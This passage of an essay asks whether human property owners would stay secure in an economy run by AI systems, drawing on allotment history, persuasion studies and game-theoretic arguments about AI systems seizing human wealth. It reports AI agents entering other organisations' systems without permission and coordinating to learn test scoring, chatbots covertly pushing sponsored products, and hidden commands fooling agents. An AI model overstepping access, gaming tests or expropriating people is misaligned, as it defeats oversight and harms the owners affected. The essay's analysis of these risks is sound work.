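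Many of the new owners had almost no cash. Their plots were often too dry or too small to farm at a profit, and they found it hard to borrow for equipment. If they couldn't pay the tax, the county sold the land. Some owners mortgaged their plots and lost them when they fell behind on the payments. Merchants and land dealers looked for people who had just received full title and offered them quick cash, sometimes far less than the land was worth.

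Fraud was common too. Some owners put their thumbprints on English deeds they couldn't read. In the 1830s, the government had forced the Cherokee and other tribes out of the Southeast and sent them to Oklahoma, where separate laws later divided the land in much the same way. Local judges there appointed guardians for Native children who owned valuable land, including oil land. Some guardians charged enormous fees or sold the children's land cheaply to their friends.

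In the 1920s, federal courts ruled that officials could not force full title on an owner during the trust period. Congress then let the government cancel such titles, but at first only if the owner had not sold or mortgaged the land, so the people who had lost the most got nothing back.

The people who bought this land were no more intelligent than the people who lost it, but they had cash, they knew the law and the prices, and local courts and officials usually favoured them. This makes the history more worrying for human owners in an AI economy, because people lost most of their land within a few decades to buyers who had no superhuman ability. The history also suggests that a longer ban on sales would have prevented many of the losses, as would a tax exemption that continued after the owner received full title.

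### An adviser who works for the owner

An AI adviser could estimate what an asset is worth, read the contract and warn the owner when someone is manipulating her. Going by the results of Zhu and colleagues, replacing a weak agent with a strong one would save the homeowner about 38,000 dollars on the sale of her house, so a good adviser could charge a substantial fee and still be worth hiring.

To get fair terms, the owner needs an adviser that isn't working for the other side. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored and asked 2,012 people to choose a book. With an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. With a chatbot instructed to push those books, 61.2% did, and fewer than a quarter of them noticed any bias. When the researchers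 warned people in advance and labelled the sponsored books, 55.5% still chose one, a drop too small to rule out chance.

The stakes were low, and most people who had wanted to keep their book still wanted it after they learned the truth. But the result is a reason to doubt that an owner would be safe just because her adviser disclosed its payments from buyers. It would be better to forbid such payments, much as lawyers may not secretly take money from the other side. But she would then have to pay for the advice herself, and the richest owners could afford the best adviser.

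She would also have to follow the advice. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, with help from an AI that plays the game better than people do. In one version the AI suggested offers, in another it commented on the player's own offers, and in a third it could trade on the player's behalf. More players preferred the suggestions (44%) than any other version, and 19% preferred to let the AI trade for them. But groups did significantly better only when players could hand over the trading, because people often changed or ignored the AI's suggestions. An owner may therefore have to give up the final say over her property to get a better price.

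The adviser would need to be superhuman to match the buyer Lermen has in mind, and it would also need to be loyal to the owner. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that loyalty, which is also a problem with AI managers. A simpler adviser could still refuse any contract it didn't fully understand, or accept only standard leases that courts had already interpreted. The owner would miss some good deals, but she would be much harder to trick.

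### Competing buyers

Competition can protect an owner who doesn't know what her asset is worth. Suppose she is ready to accept 6 for her plot, but one firm would pay up to 60 and another up to 50. In an open auction, the bidding stops at about 50. She doesn't have to outwit either firm, though she does have to pay for the auction and wait for it to finish.

The auction works only if the bidders compete. If both firms use copies of the same AI system, the copies might find it easy to keep their bids low without an explicit agreement. If only one firm wants the plot, the bidding stops just above the neighbour's 2.

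The owner's agent also has to compare the bids properly. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated markets in which AI agents shopped for up to 100 imaginary customers among 300 businesses. The agents accepted the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. Showing the agents 100 search results instead of three reduced their customers' total gain by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4 and by 4% with GPT-4o. Fake awards and hidden commands in the businesses' descriptions also fooled several weaker models, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune.

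An owner could avoid the first of these problems by collecting sealed bids and opening them all on the same day, so that a fast bidder has no advantage over a generous one. Newer agents may also compare offers better than these did.

### Leases and waiting periods

Leasing limits the damage from a mistake. If the owner accepts a rent of 6 when she could have had 31, a one-year lease costs her 25, and she can ask for more next year. If she sells the plot at a price based on a rent of 6, she loses that 25 every year.

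A company that installs solar panels needs many years to earn back the cost, so it will pay less for a short lease or go elsewhere. Short leases also make the owner bargain repeatedly with a tenant that knows more about her each time. A 99-year lease at a fixed rent gives the company security but is almost the same as a sale. Native owners could lease their plots from 1891, and many accepted very low rents because they had few other ways to earn money from the land.

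A waiting period gives an owner time to recover from a persuasive conversation and ask someone else for advice. Americans can already cancel many door-to-door purchases within three business days. They have the same right for many loans secured on the home they live in, though not for the loan they used to buy it. Federal law gives home sellers no general right to cancel the sale.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured their effects immediately and then months later, so it is unclear whether a wait of three days, or even thirty, would be long enough. The rule would also have to stop the buyer's AI from contacting the owner during the wait, or it could keep persuading her. Another rule could limit the AI to short messages at human speed, although the slowed-down AI was still as persuasive as a coached champion debater.

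If owners could cancel a sale during a waiting period, buyers would offer less to cover that risk. If land prices rise by 30% a year, a plot gains about 7% in 90 days, which will tempt the owner to cancel and keep it. The delay is hardest on owners who need money at once, who are also the most likely to accept a bad price.

If an owner is selling only because she can't pay her property tax, a cheaper remedy is to let her postpone it. Some American states already let older homeowners do this until they sell or die. The government has to wait for its money, and the debt grows with interest, so her heirs get less. But she can stay in her house, and nobody can use the tax bill to rush her into a sale.

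### Trusts and limits on sale

An owner who doubts her own judgement could put her property in a trust, where a trustee manages it and pays her the income. Most American states enforce "spendthrift" trusts, which prevent the person receiving the income from selling her right to future payments. If a chatbot talked her into signing away her share of such a trust, the signature would have no effect.

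Trustees charge for this work, and a fee of 1% a year on the shareholder's 400,000 dollars would be 4,000 dollars, or half of her dividends. A buyer could also try to persuade the trustee, and a bad trustee can do as much harm as a bad deal. The federal government remained trustee for much of the surviving Native land but kept such poor accounts that it couldn't show owners how much their land had earned. In 2009 it agreed to settle a lawsuit over this for 3.4 billion dollars.

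A law could go further and forbid people to sell certain property. Congress did something close to this in 1934, when it stopped dividing reservations and extended the trust on the remaining Native land indefinitely. The rapid losses ended, but owners couldn't easily sell their land or borrow against it. As they died, their heirs inherited smaller and smaller fractions of each plot. In *Hodel v. Irving* (1987), the Supreme Court described a 40-acre plot with 439 owners, two-thirds of whom received less than a dollar a year in rent. The plot was worth $8,000, and the government spent an estimated $17,560 a year administering it.

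A ban on selling homes would protect our homeowner from a clever buyer, but it would also stop her from selling to pay for a nursing home or move near her children. Worse, it would tie her to an asset that is likely to lose most of its share of a growing economy. A ban on selling her part of a broad share fund would restrict her less, because the fund can change its investments without her selling anything. But she would still have no way to raise a large sum in an emergency.

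If the ban applied only to people whom officials considered incompetent, those officials would have great power over them, as they did over Native owners after 1906. If it applied to everyone, it would restrict many people who could manage well without it. A milder rule could let people sell any property beyond what they need to provide a basic income. They would lose some freedom over the protected part, but nobody could persuade them to sign away their last source of income.

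## Ask whether AI systems would have reason to respect human ownership

Trusts, waiting periods and bans on sale protect an owner only if a court enforces them and the buyer obeys the court. In the earlier example of the plot, a firm could seize the land at a cost of 3 in fines, guards and lost customers. If AI systems ran most firms and could overpower the police, fines and guards would cost them very little. People's property would then be safe only if taking it were a bad idea for the AI systems for some reason other than fear of the police.

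### Peace through trade

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, look to trade for a reason AI systems might respect human ownership. They start from present law, under which a company may shut down or retrain an AI system whenever it likes. In their model, people and AI systems can each attack the other side or leave it alone. People attack by shutting the AI systems down, retraining them or controlling them completely, while AI systems attack by permanently stopping people from pursuing their own goals. The table shows what each side gets.

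| | People attack | People leave AI systems alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems attack | 1,000 each | AI systems 5,000, people 0 |
| AI systems leave people alone | AI systems 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people leave the AI systems alone, the AI systems get 3,000 by leaving people alone and 5,000 by attacking. If people attack, the AI systems get nothing by not attacking and 1,000 by attacking. Attacking is better for them either way, and the same is true for people. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, though they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The exact numbers don't matter, only which are larger.

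Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make ordinary contracts with people, such as computing time in exchange for a new vaccine. A court can enforce a deal of that size, but it could not enforce a peace treaty, because a successful attacker would leave no court to hear the complaint. In their example, each deal gives each side a payoff of 3, and the two sides can keep dealing until one of them attacks. After 1,667 deals, each side has gained 5,001, which is more than it could have won by attacking.

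Trade makes peace possible in this model but doesn't guarantee it, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking too. Peace also requires trade with no known end. If both sides know which deal will be the last, each would gain more by attacking than by completing it. Neither can then trust the other in the deal before that, and by the same reasoning cooperation fails in every earlier deal.

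Salib and Goldstein leave impatience out of their model for simplicity, though they note that it would raise the number of deals needed. If a deal next round is worth only d times as much as a deal now, an endless series of deals is worth 3/(1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. With one deal a day, a side need only value next year's gains at more than about 80% of today's, but with one deal a year the figure rises to 99.94%. The model also keeps the prize for attacking at 5,000, although it would grow every year if people saved what they earned from trade.

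The larger problem for our four owners is that they have almost no work to sell. Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails once human labour is worthless to AI systems. Like Noah Smith, they think human labour could keep its value for a long time if AI systems are short of computer chips, but not if they are short of energy. AI systems might also trade with people for land or minerals, but Salib and Goldstein think this would keep the peace only until the AI systems had what they wanted.

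An owner could make that trade last by leasing her land instead of selling it. But a lease doesn't protect her the way a job protects a worker, because a tenant that kills her keeps the land and no longer owes rent, while an employer that kills a worker loses the worker's labor. People who live on income from property need protection that doesn't depend on their being useful.

### An argument that covers idle owners

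Guive Assadi offers one. He assumes that AI systems may not want to hire people for anything, and argues as follows:

1. AI systems will need secure property among themselves, so that each knows what it may use and has a reason to work and invest.
2. Property is secure when everyone expects everyone else to respect it.
3. If AI systems took everything people owned, they would weaken that expectation. Each would have to wonder whether it was next, and all of them would invest less, leaving less for anyone to buy.
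4. They would lose more this way than they gained from the taking, so they would leave people's property alone.

The argument requires AI systems to own things, because a system that owns nothing has nothing to lose. It doesn't require them to like people or to fear losing a fight with them. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Assadi said that AI systems should be able to earn wages, refuse work, make contracts and hold any asset a person can hold. He would give these rights only to systems whose goals stay fairly constant across situations, and he didn't think Claude Opus 4.5 qualified.

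Assadi's main illustration is Alaska, where private and state property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the Constitution to take it, and they would easily win a war. He grants that they care about Alaskans, but he thinks they hold back mainly because, if they took the property, every other state would see that it could be next, and the economy would collapse.

The Alaska example is less helpful than it looks, because Alaskans might be protected by their work, their votes in national elections, their relatives in other states, or the damage they could do before they lost. Human owners in an AI economy might have only others' fear of being next to protect them, so a case where that fear worked alone would be better evidence.

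### What happened when Russia abolished private trade

Assadi uses War Communism, the Bolsheviks' policy from 1918 to 1921, to show how much damage insecure property can do. The government nationalised industry without compensation, took grain from peasants and banned most private trade. He said in the AXRP interview that industrial output fell by 80%, urban wages by about two-thirds and the grain harvest by 40%, and that Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60% of their people.

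These figures are close to those in standard histories. In *An Economic History of the USSR*, Alec Nove puts the output of large-scale industry in 1921 at about a fifth of its 1913 level, and the output of all industry, including small workshops, at nearer 30%. He puts farm output at about 60% of its earlier level. Petrograd lost roughly two-thirds of its people and Moscow about half.

But War Communism wasn't the only cause. Russia fought a world war and then a civil war in those years. The Bolsheviks lost control of major coal, oil and grain regions for long periods, other countries blockaded their trade, and a severe drought struck in 1921. The economic historians Andrei Markevich and Mark Harrison found that the economy did better in the First World War than earlier scholars had believed, and so did worse in the civil war. Their finding places most of the collapse in the Bolshevik years,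 but it can't separate the effects of the policy from those of the fighting. Output recovered quickly after Lenin allowed private trade again in 1921, but peace also returned that year.

Even if the policy did most of the damage, the comparison is limited because the Bolsheviks took grain from the peasants who grew it, while human owners in an AI economy wouldn't be producing anything. Peasants who expected to lose their surplus planted less. War Communism is therefore good evidence for the first step of Assadi's argument, that robbing producers ruins an economy, but it provides little evidence for the third step, that robbing idle owners would frighten the producers.

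Japan's land reform is a closer test. After the Second World War, under American occupation, the government made landlords sell it most of their rented farmland at fixed prices, and inflation soon made the payments almost worthless. It then sold the land cheaply to the tenants who farmed it. Factory owners and shopkeepers kept investing, and Japan became one of the fastest-growing economies in the world. The reform was lawful and limited, and landlords kept their homes, votes and some of their land, so it was far from the total seizure Assadi has in mind. But it shows that a government can take most of the property of an idle class without making everyone else feel unsafe. Our landowner, who lives on rent from a rancher, belongs to such a class.

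### Idle people and obsolete machines

Filan made a similar objection in the interview. Property rights are valuable because they encourage useful agents to work and invest. If people do nothing useful, AI systems could end people's property rights and keep those of every system that works. A working system would have no reason to expect to lose its own rights.

Assadi replied that AI systems will become obsolete too. Suppose there are three kinds of AI, and the weakest is still useful when the others propose to rob people. Better systems will eventually replace it, and it will then be an idle owner living on its savings. If it has helped set the precedent that idle owners lose everything, it will lose those savings. So it has a reason to defend human owners now, much as workers who hope to retire have a reason to defend pensions.

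Assadi also asked why people could not upgrade themselves if AI systems could avoid this fate through constant upgrades. Filan thought this would be harder for people, because engineers can design an AI system to accept improvements, but nobody designed the brain to do so.

Assadi's reply is the most original part of his case, and it works for some kinds of AI system. But it assumes that an old system remains a separate owner and can use its savings to pursue its own goals. A system might instead leave everything to a newer one with the same goals. If its goal were to discover prime numbers, as in an example from Salib and Goldstein, it could give its money to a successor that finds them faster. It would never become an idle owner, so the new rule would hardly threaten it.

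Some systems might be so good that they never expect to become obsolete, but Assadi thinks they could still depend on weaker systems that do expect it. Suppose the best systems do 60% of the work and weaker ones do 40%. If the best systems robbed people, the weaker ones might strike or demand higher pay. Filan pointed out that the best systems could seize the weaker ones' computers and run copies of themselves there. Assadi answered that the weaker systems might destroy the computers first, and that simple, repetitive jobs may always suit small, cheap models. In this version, the weaker systems' ability to do damage protects people, who could not do that damage themselves.

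### One dominant system, or many that act as one

Assadi says his argument fails if one AI system becomes stronger than everyone else combined, if AI systems coordinate so well that they no longer need property rights, or if they settle on a rule that protects only AI systems.

A single dominant system would have nobody to fear and no economy to preserve. Assadi thinks one could emerge if AI systems that improve their own software set off a runaway process. He borrows a measure from Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, which counts how many times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Improvement speeds up if the number is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Assadi thinks it may have been above 1 in recent years, but he expects it to be lower when AI systems have to improve without new chips or new outside data. At the start of 2026 he put the chance of a runaway process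 at 5% to 10%. The data behind the measure are very noisy, as he acknowledges, so the estimate is little more than an informed guess.

Near-perfect coordination would have the same effect, because many systems could then act as one. Assadi doubts that intelligence alone would produce such coordination. Even perfectly rational parties can fail to agree if each hides what it can do or if neither can commit to keeping a promise. AI systems might show each other their internal workings, but nobody can yet read a neural network well enough to be sure what it will do. They might also build a "treaty bot", an AI that both sides design to enforce their agreement, but one side could hide a back door in it.

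AI systems could also coordinate much better than people do without coordinating perfectly. Assadi compares Amazon with a man selling ice cream on a beach. The man couldn't understand Amazon's contracts or software, yet Amazon doesn't take his cart. The comparison shows that two parties don't need similar abilities to live under the same law. But a government stronger than Amazon protects the ice-cream seller. In an economy run by AI systems, that protector would probably have to be other AI systems.

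### A rule that protects only AI systems

Simon Lermen, who argued that people would sign away their property, also thinks that AI systems could recognise one another's claims and ignore humans'. This is a stronger objection than Filan's. Any AI system may become idle one day, but none will become human, so a rule that protects only AI systems threatens none of them.

Rules of this kind have lasted for centuries. English and American law gave a husband control of most of what his wife owned until legislatures changed it in the nineteenth century. Men didn't see this as a threat to their own property, because the rule applied only to wives. Trade and investment flourished in the meantime.

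Assadi doubts that AI systems would see themselves as one side and people as the other. If AI systems and people work in the same firms for decades, a dispute is more likely to set one mixed group against another. He adds that most divisions between groups never lead to war, and that wars of extermination have usually come from irrational ideology or from a need to carry out a threat. But he thinks AI systems might unite against people if people denied them all rights, just as rebelling slaves have sometimes killed free people indiscriminately.

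Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, asks the more basic question of why law is stable at all. In her account, law works because a large majority commits to siding with whoever is being robbed. Anyone who wants to rob a minority must secretly recruit most of that majority, and any recruit might report the plot. Those who join also worry about the precedent, since each successful robbery makes the next one easier to organise. Neither the risk of being reported nor the worry about precedent depends on the members of the majority being human.

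Grace also suggests that people may respect the law partly because they feel compassion for one another and tend to do what everyone else does. If these traits are the main reason human law has kept the peace, its record is a poor guide to what AI systems would do. To test this, she suggests looking at groups that get little sympathy, such as criminals and hated minorities. She guesses that the law treats them badly but that they would fare much worse without it, though she says she has not studied the matter closely.

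Assadi says that hunter-gatherers had very little private property, and that a skilled hunter who refused to share his kill faced ridicule, then exclusion and sometimes murder. So property doesn't seem to depend on an inborn respect for it, and AI systems could develop it without that instinct. But this doesn't answer Grace's worry about compassion, because people may have worked out property rights for practical reasons and still spare the weak partly because they feel sorry for them.

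Grace's account also explains why a clear dividing line between groups is dangerous. If everyone can see who the victims would be, the robbers don't need to plot in secret, because each can guess which side the others will take. The robbery also looks like a special case, so nobody expects it to spread. Grace therefore favours a wide variety of AI systems, including mixtures of human and machine, and opposes separate laws for AI. Some American states have passed or considered laws that bar all AI systems from owning property, and these draw the kind of line she warns against.

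### Tasmania

Assadi points out that even conquerors rarely take everything. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands under British rule, and members of the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles. After the Mongols conquered northern China, some of them reportedly wanted to kill the farmers and turn the country into pasture, until their adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded them to collect taxes instead. But the Mongols spared the farmers because farmers could pay taxes, and conquerors kept local rulers because they helped to control the population. These cases are less comforting for people who can't work, because someone whose labour is worthless offers a conqueror neither advantage.

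Assadi himself names Tasmania as the most plausible case in which taking everything benefited the takers. British settlers arrived in 1803 on an island that the sea had cut off from mainland Australia for about 12,000 years. In the war that followed, mostly in the 1820s, settlers and soldiers killed many of the Aboriginal Tasmanians. Settlers took their land, and the colonial government moved about 200 survivors to Flinders Island, where most soon died.

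Assadi gives three reasons for the outcome: the gap in technology was enormous, there was no Tasmanian authority to negotiate with, and the two peoples had never shared a system of property. The second is wrong, because a government agent, George Augustus Robinson, travelled the island and negotiated with its people for several years. Some historians believe that he persuaded them to leave by promising that they could come back, and that the government broke the promise. Assadi also says the Tasmanians are "basically extinct", although thousands of people today trace their descent from them.

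The settlers could therefore have made and kept a bargain, but they took the whole island and suffered very little for it. They went on respecting one another's farms, and the Tasmanians' loss of their land does not seem to have made any sheep farmer fear for his own. This is what Lermen's objection would predict.

Assadi's one remaining good reply is that people and AI systems could share a legal system long before the gap between them became so wide. The settlers never recognised the Tasmanians as owners, so taking their land broke no rule that the settlers relied on. AI systems that had spent decades buying, leasing and suing under human law would break their own rules if they took human property. But a shared legal system is not always enough. The Cherokee lost their land despite having treaties with the United States.

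### How much damage would make taking a mistake

Assadi doesn't say how large the loss of trust would have to be, but a simple calculation, which is not his, shows that it depends on how much people own. Suppose people own a share h of all wealth and AI systems own the rest. If the AI systems take everything, and the fighting and loss of trust destroy a share d of all wealth, the AI systems go from owning 1 − h to owning 1 − d. As a group, they gain only if d is less than h.

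The table sets total wealth at 100 and shows what the AI systems own before and after.

| People's share (h) | AI systems own before | After, if 0.5% is lost | After, if 5% is lost | After, if 60% is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 99.5 | 95 | 40 |
| 1% | 99 | 99.5 | 95 | 40 |

If people own half of the world's wealth, AI systems gain by seizing that half unless doing so destroys more than half of all wealth. If people own 1%, seizing it would be a bad mistake even if it destroyed only 5% of all wealth. As people's share shrinks, they have less influence, but AI systems also have less to gain by taking their property.

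The damage may be easier to think of as a delay. In an economy that grows by 30% a year, destroying half of all wealth sets growth back by about two years and eight months, while destroying 1% sets it back by two weeks. If people own 1% of all wealth, AI systems that rob them lose more than they gain if dealing with the resulting mistrust delays growth by more than two weeks.

The fear of being next is a weaker deterrent when people own a larger share of the wealth. If people own 1%, each AI system that shares equally in the spoils grows about 1% richer. Seizing the property isn't worth it if the precedent adds more than about one percentage point to the system's own risk of losing everything later. If people own half, each system doubles its wealth, and the added risk would have to exceed 50 points to outweigh the gain.

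However, h and d may fall together. People who own only 1% of the world can't resist much, and taking their property may not frighten anyone else if every AI system regards them as a special case. If the damage falls to 0.1%, taking the 1% becomes profitable again. The calculation therefore shows only that poor owners are safer if the loss of trust stays about the same size while their share shrinks.

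The most dangerous period could come early, when AI systems are already strong enough to win a war with few losses and people still own most things. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, a war would destroy 20% of all wealth and give each side a 50% chance of winning the rest, so each side would expect to end up with 40% of the original wealth. AI systems would then prefer peace if people owned less than 60%. If the AI systems had a 95% chance of winning, they would expect 76%, and would prefer peace only if people owned less than 24%.

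With a 5% chance of winning, people would expect only 4% of all wealth from such a war, so they would rather accept a settlement that left them 5%. AI systems could therefore take most of what people owned just by threatening war, as the firm that could cheaply seize a plot got it for a low rent. Assadi accepts that partial takings can be rational, and he thinks people might end up with such a settlement if they denied AI systems all rights. His argument is much stronger against AI systems taking everything than against their taking a large part.

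The calculation also treats AI systems as a group, while a thief usually acts alone. Suppose 1,000 equally rich AI systems own 99% of all wealth, and one of them steals human property worth 0.01% of all wealth. The theft makes everyone more cautious, which destroys another 0.1%. The AI systems together lose about ten times what the thief gained, but the thief bears only about a thousandth of the damage and keeps everything it stole. It therefore has reason to steal again unless other AI systems punish it.

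Filan worried about how such thefts would spread. He imagined each AI system having a 0.5% chance of taking some human property, and the others seeing less reason to hold back after the first theft. If the chances are independent, the risk that at least one system starts is 39% with 100 systems and 92% with 500. Assadi agreed that this was somewhat concerning, but replied that AI systems might police one another to protect the system they all use. His argument doesn't explain why any one of them would help with the policing, even though they would all have a reason to want it.

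### Sunlight

In a 2024 essay, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people would not be safe just because they own so little. He imagined superintelligent AI systems that surround the Sun with solar panels. Leaving a gap for Earth would mean giving up only about 0.000000045% of the Sun's light, but Yudkowsky argued that theystems would not do it just because the loss was small. He compared this to asking Bernard Arnault, the head of the luxury-goods group LVMH, for $77. That was the same fraction of Arnault's wealth, which was about $170 billion at the time, and Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who asks.

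That is a good answer to people who expect AI systems to be generous, but Assadi's argument doesn't rely on generosity. Arnault may refuse to give a stranger $77, but he doesn't steal $77 from strangers either, because the trouble would outweigh the gain. By the rule above, blocking Earth's light would benefit the AI systems only if it destroyed less than 0.000000045% of their wealth. If their economy grew by 30% a year, delaying that growth by a twentieth of a second would wipe out the gain.

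So if AI systems had any serious worry about precedent, they would leave the gap. Yudkowsky expects them to have no such worry, because he thinks superintelligent systems could make reliable agreements with one another that exclude people. In that case d is zero, and even the smallest share is worth taking. He and Assadi therefore disagree about how well AI systems would coordinate, and the size of Earth's share can't resolve that disagreement.

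Blocking the light also might not count as theft. In 1959 a Florida court let the Fontainebleau Hotel in Miami Beach build a tower that shaded its neighbour's swimming pool, because landowners there had no general right to sunlight that crossed someone else's land. AI systems could likewise put up panels in space that blocked the sunlight without violating anyone's title to land on Earth. Fear that their own property would be taken next wouldn't stop them, because they would not have broken any rule that protects it. People would need a legal right to sunlight, and to other things they have always had for free, before AI systems started building.

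### What AI agents have done so far

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission during security tests. In the largest case, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

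These incidents show that AI agents will sometimes cross other people's boundaries when doing so helps with a task, and that large numbers of them can coordinate without a person arranging it. Both are reasons not to rely on present systems behaving well. The agents' cooperation also makes near-perfect coordination more plausible, although copies of one company's model can probably work together more easily than rival systems could.

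Assadi's argument depends on AI systems giving up a gain today to protect a system they will rely on for years, and the agents in these incidents did the opposite for the sake of a test. The incidents don't show whether his proposal would work, because the agents owned nothing and had no savings to worry about. They also don't show that the agents wanted to acquire property or harm people. Owning property might make future AI systems more careful, but nobody has tried it.

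### Owning what AI systems also own

If Assadi is right, a person's claim to an asset is safest when AI systems hold the same kind of asset under the same rules, because attacking her claim would then cast doubt on their own.

The shareholder could benefit most from this, because she has very little control over her companies. If AI systems also invested in her fund, her shares would be identical to theirs, and a company that stopped paying dividends would hurt them as much as her. Brokers know who their customers are, so it wouldn't be difficult to identify the human investors and rob only them. But every AI investor would then have to accept that a shareholder's rights can depend on who she is.

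The bondholder is in a similar position if AI systems also lend to the government. A general default would cost them money, and a default on human lenders alone would make AI lenders wonder whether they would be next. The payments to the bondholder also shrink every year as a share of a growing economy, so there is less and less to gain by stopping them.

The landowner is easier to single out. Her fields have one named owner and would grow grass or hold solar panels just as well without her. AI systems that owned neighbouring land might object to a seizure, but they might also want her fields for themselves. The homeowner has less to fear for her building, since a cheap house is of little use to an AI-run firm, but the firm may want the land under it.

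All of this depends on AI systems having property to lose. As long as the law treats them only as other people's property, the fear of losing their own property next gives them no reason to spare any of the four.

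## Ask whether governments would keep enforcing human ownership

Until AI systems own property, people's claims are secure only as long as governments enforce them. The landowner's title, the legal record that the fields are hers, does not keep anyone out by itself. If a firm parks its machines on her land without her permission, she needs a judge to order them off, a sheriff to carry out the order, and a legislature that has not changed the law.

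### How an owner can keep her title and lose its value

A government can usually take the value of private property without abolishing ownership. Under Henry George's proposed tax on the full rent of land, for example, landowners would keep their deeds, but nobody would pay to buy the bare land.

Regulation can do similar damage. In 1926 the Supreme Court upheld a zoning plan in Euclid, Ohio, although a company complained that limits on industry cut the value of its land from $10,000 an acre to $2,500. The company kept its title and received no compensation.

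American governments may also buy property against the owner's will if they pay "just compensation", which usually means the market price. In *Kelo v. New London* (2005), the Supreme Court let a Connecticut city buy people's homes this way for a private development that was never built. A forced purchase takes away the owner's power to refuse. Suppose one firm would pay up to 60 a year for a plot, and the next-highest offer is 2, from a neighbour. The owner might bargain with the firm for a rent of 31. If the city buys the plot for the firm, and a court values it by what anyone else would pay, she gets a price based on the neighbour's offer of 2.

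A bondholder can lose even when the government pays every dollar it owes, either through inflation or because the government redefines the dollar. Many American bonds once promised repayment in gold. Congress cancelled that promise in 1933, and the government then raised the price of gold from $20.67 an ounce to $35. A bondholder named John Perry sued for the difference. In *Perry v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court agreed that Congress had no power to break the government's own promise, but held that Perry had not proved a loss, so he got nothing extra.

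Officials can also stop enforcing the law without changing it. If a sheriff never removes trespassers from certain people's land, those people have lost their titles in practice, without a vote or a court case.

Democracies have used most of these powers for a long time and still protect most property fairly well. The worry is that they hold back partly because they need people's work.

### Why governments have needed people

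*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments have served their citizens partly because they needed them. Citizens did the work, paid the taxes and fought the wars, and even dictators needed people to staff the secret police. Rulers who needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend the vote.

Kulveit and colleagues describe how AI could end this dependence. If most tax revenue comes from AI systems and the companies that run them, a government loses little when its citizens are poor or badly educated. Soldiers and police can refuse to fire on a crowd or stand aside while others overthrow the government, but robots that follow orders would not. AI systems might also draft and interpret laws that people cannot understand without an AI system's help. An owner could then hold a valid deed and not know how to defend it.

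This could happen without anyone planning it, because each step saves money or helps a country keep up with its rivals. Elections may continue throughout.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) puts more weight on the motives of whoever holds power. It argues that governments and large companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits, and because they can threaten those in power by voting or revolting. AI that replaces workers removes the economic reason and may weaken the political one.

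One chapter, which grew out of an earlier essay by Laine, gives three reasons why governments have treated people better over the past few centuries: the moral ideas of the Enlightenment, growing wealth, and the advantage that a state gains from free and educated workers. AI should increase wealth, and its effect on moral ideas is hard to predict, but it would remove the advantage of having free and educated workers. The chapter also argues that money will matter more after AI replaces workers. Money can't easily buy a brilliant scientist today, but it could buy a thousand copies of an AI scientist. So people who own a lot when AI replaces workers would keep their lead permanently.

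That last prediction is hard to reconcile with the rest, because a lead in wealth lasts only if somebody enforces the owners' titles. A government funded by taxes from machines needs the machines to keep running, but it doesn't need any particular person to own them. Workers are different, because nobody can confiscate a surgeon's skill, and a surgeon who loses all her pay stops operating. If the government took our landowner's fields, the solar panels on them would keep producing the same power. The very rich might still protect themselves through lobbying and organisation, so the more likely danger is that only large fortunes stay safe.

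The pressure on governments that both works describe could fail. Carvalho's *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) treats the breakdown of democratic institutions under AI as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome bad enough to study. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while armies still needed human mechanics, the mechanics could refuse to work.

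### What oil did to governments

Some governments already get most of their money from sources other than their people's work, usually oil. Political scientists call them rentier states, and Drago and Laine use them as a preview of an AI economy.

The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared two oil-rich autocracies, Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Each earned slightly more than 8,000 dollars a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the oil money.

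Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by what each ruler feared. Oman's Sultan Qaboos took power in 1970 during a rebellion in the south, and he fought it partly by providing schools and clinics. Drago and Laine don't find this reassuring, because a ruler who buys off a rebellion can return to repression later, and AI surveillance and armed drones might make rebellion hopeless.

Oil money can also make property less secure. In November 2017 the Saudi government detained hundreds of princes, officials and businessmen, many of them in the Ritz-Carlton hotel in Riyadh. It called this an anti-corruption campaign and later announced that it had recovered more than $100 billion in cash, land and shares, mostly through private settlements. Some of the detainees may well have been corrupt, but none had an independent court to appeal to, and the government did not depend on their taxes.

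Norway is the usual counterexample. Its oil fund was worth over $1.7 trillion when Drago and Laine wrote, or more than $300,000 per Norwegian, and it has some of the world's highest living standards. But Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials and working courts long before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found in 2019 that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not.

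This is good news for owners in established democracies, but Norway is weaker evidence than it seems. Oil supplies about 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue, compared with 75% in Saudi Arabia, according to Drago and Laine. Norway still needs nurses, engineers and taxpayers, so its example doesn't show whether a democracy can survive without them.

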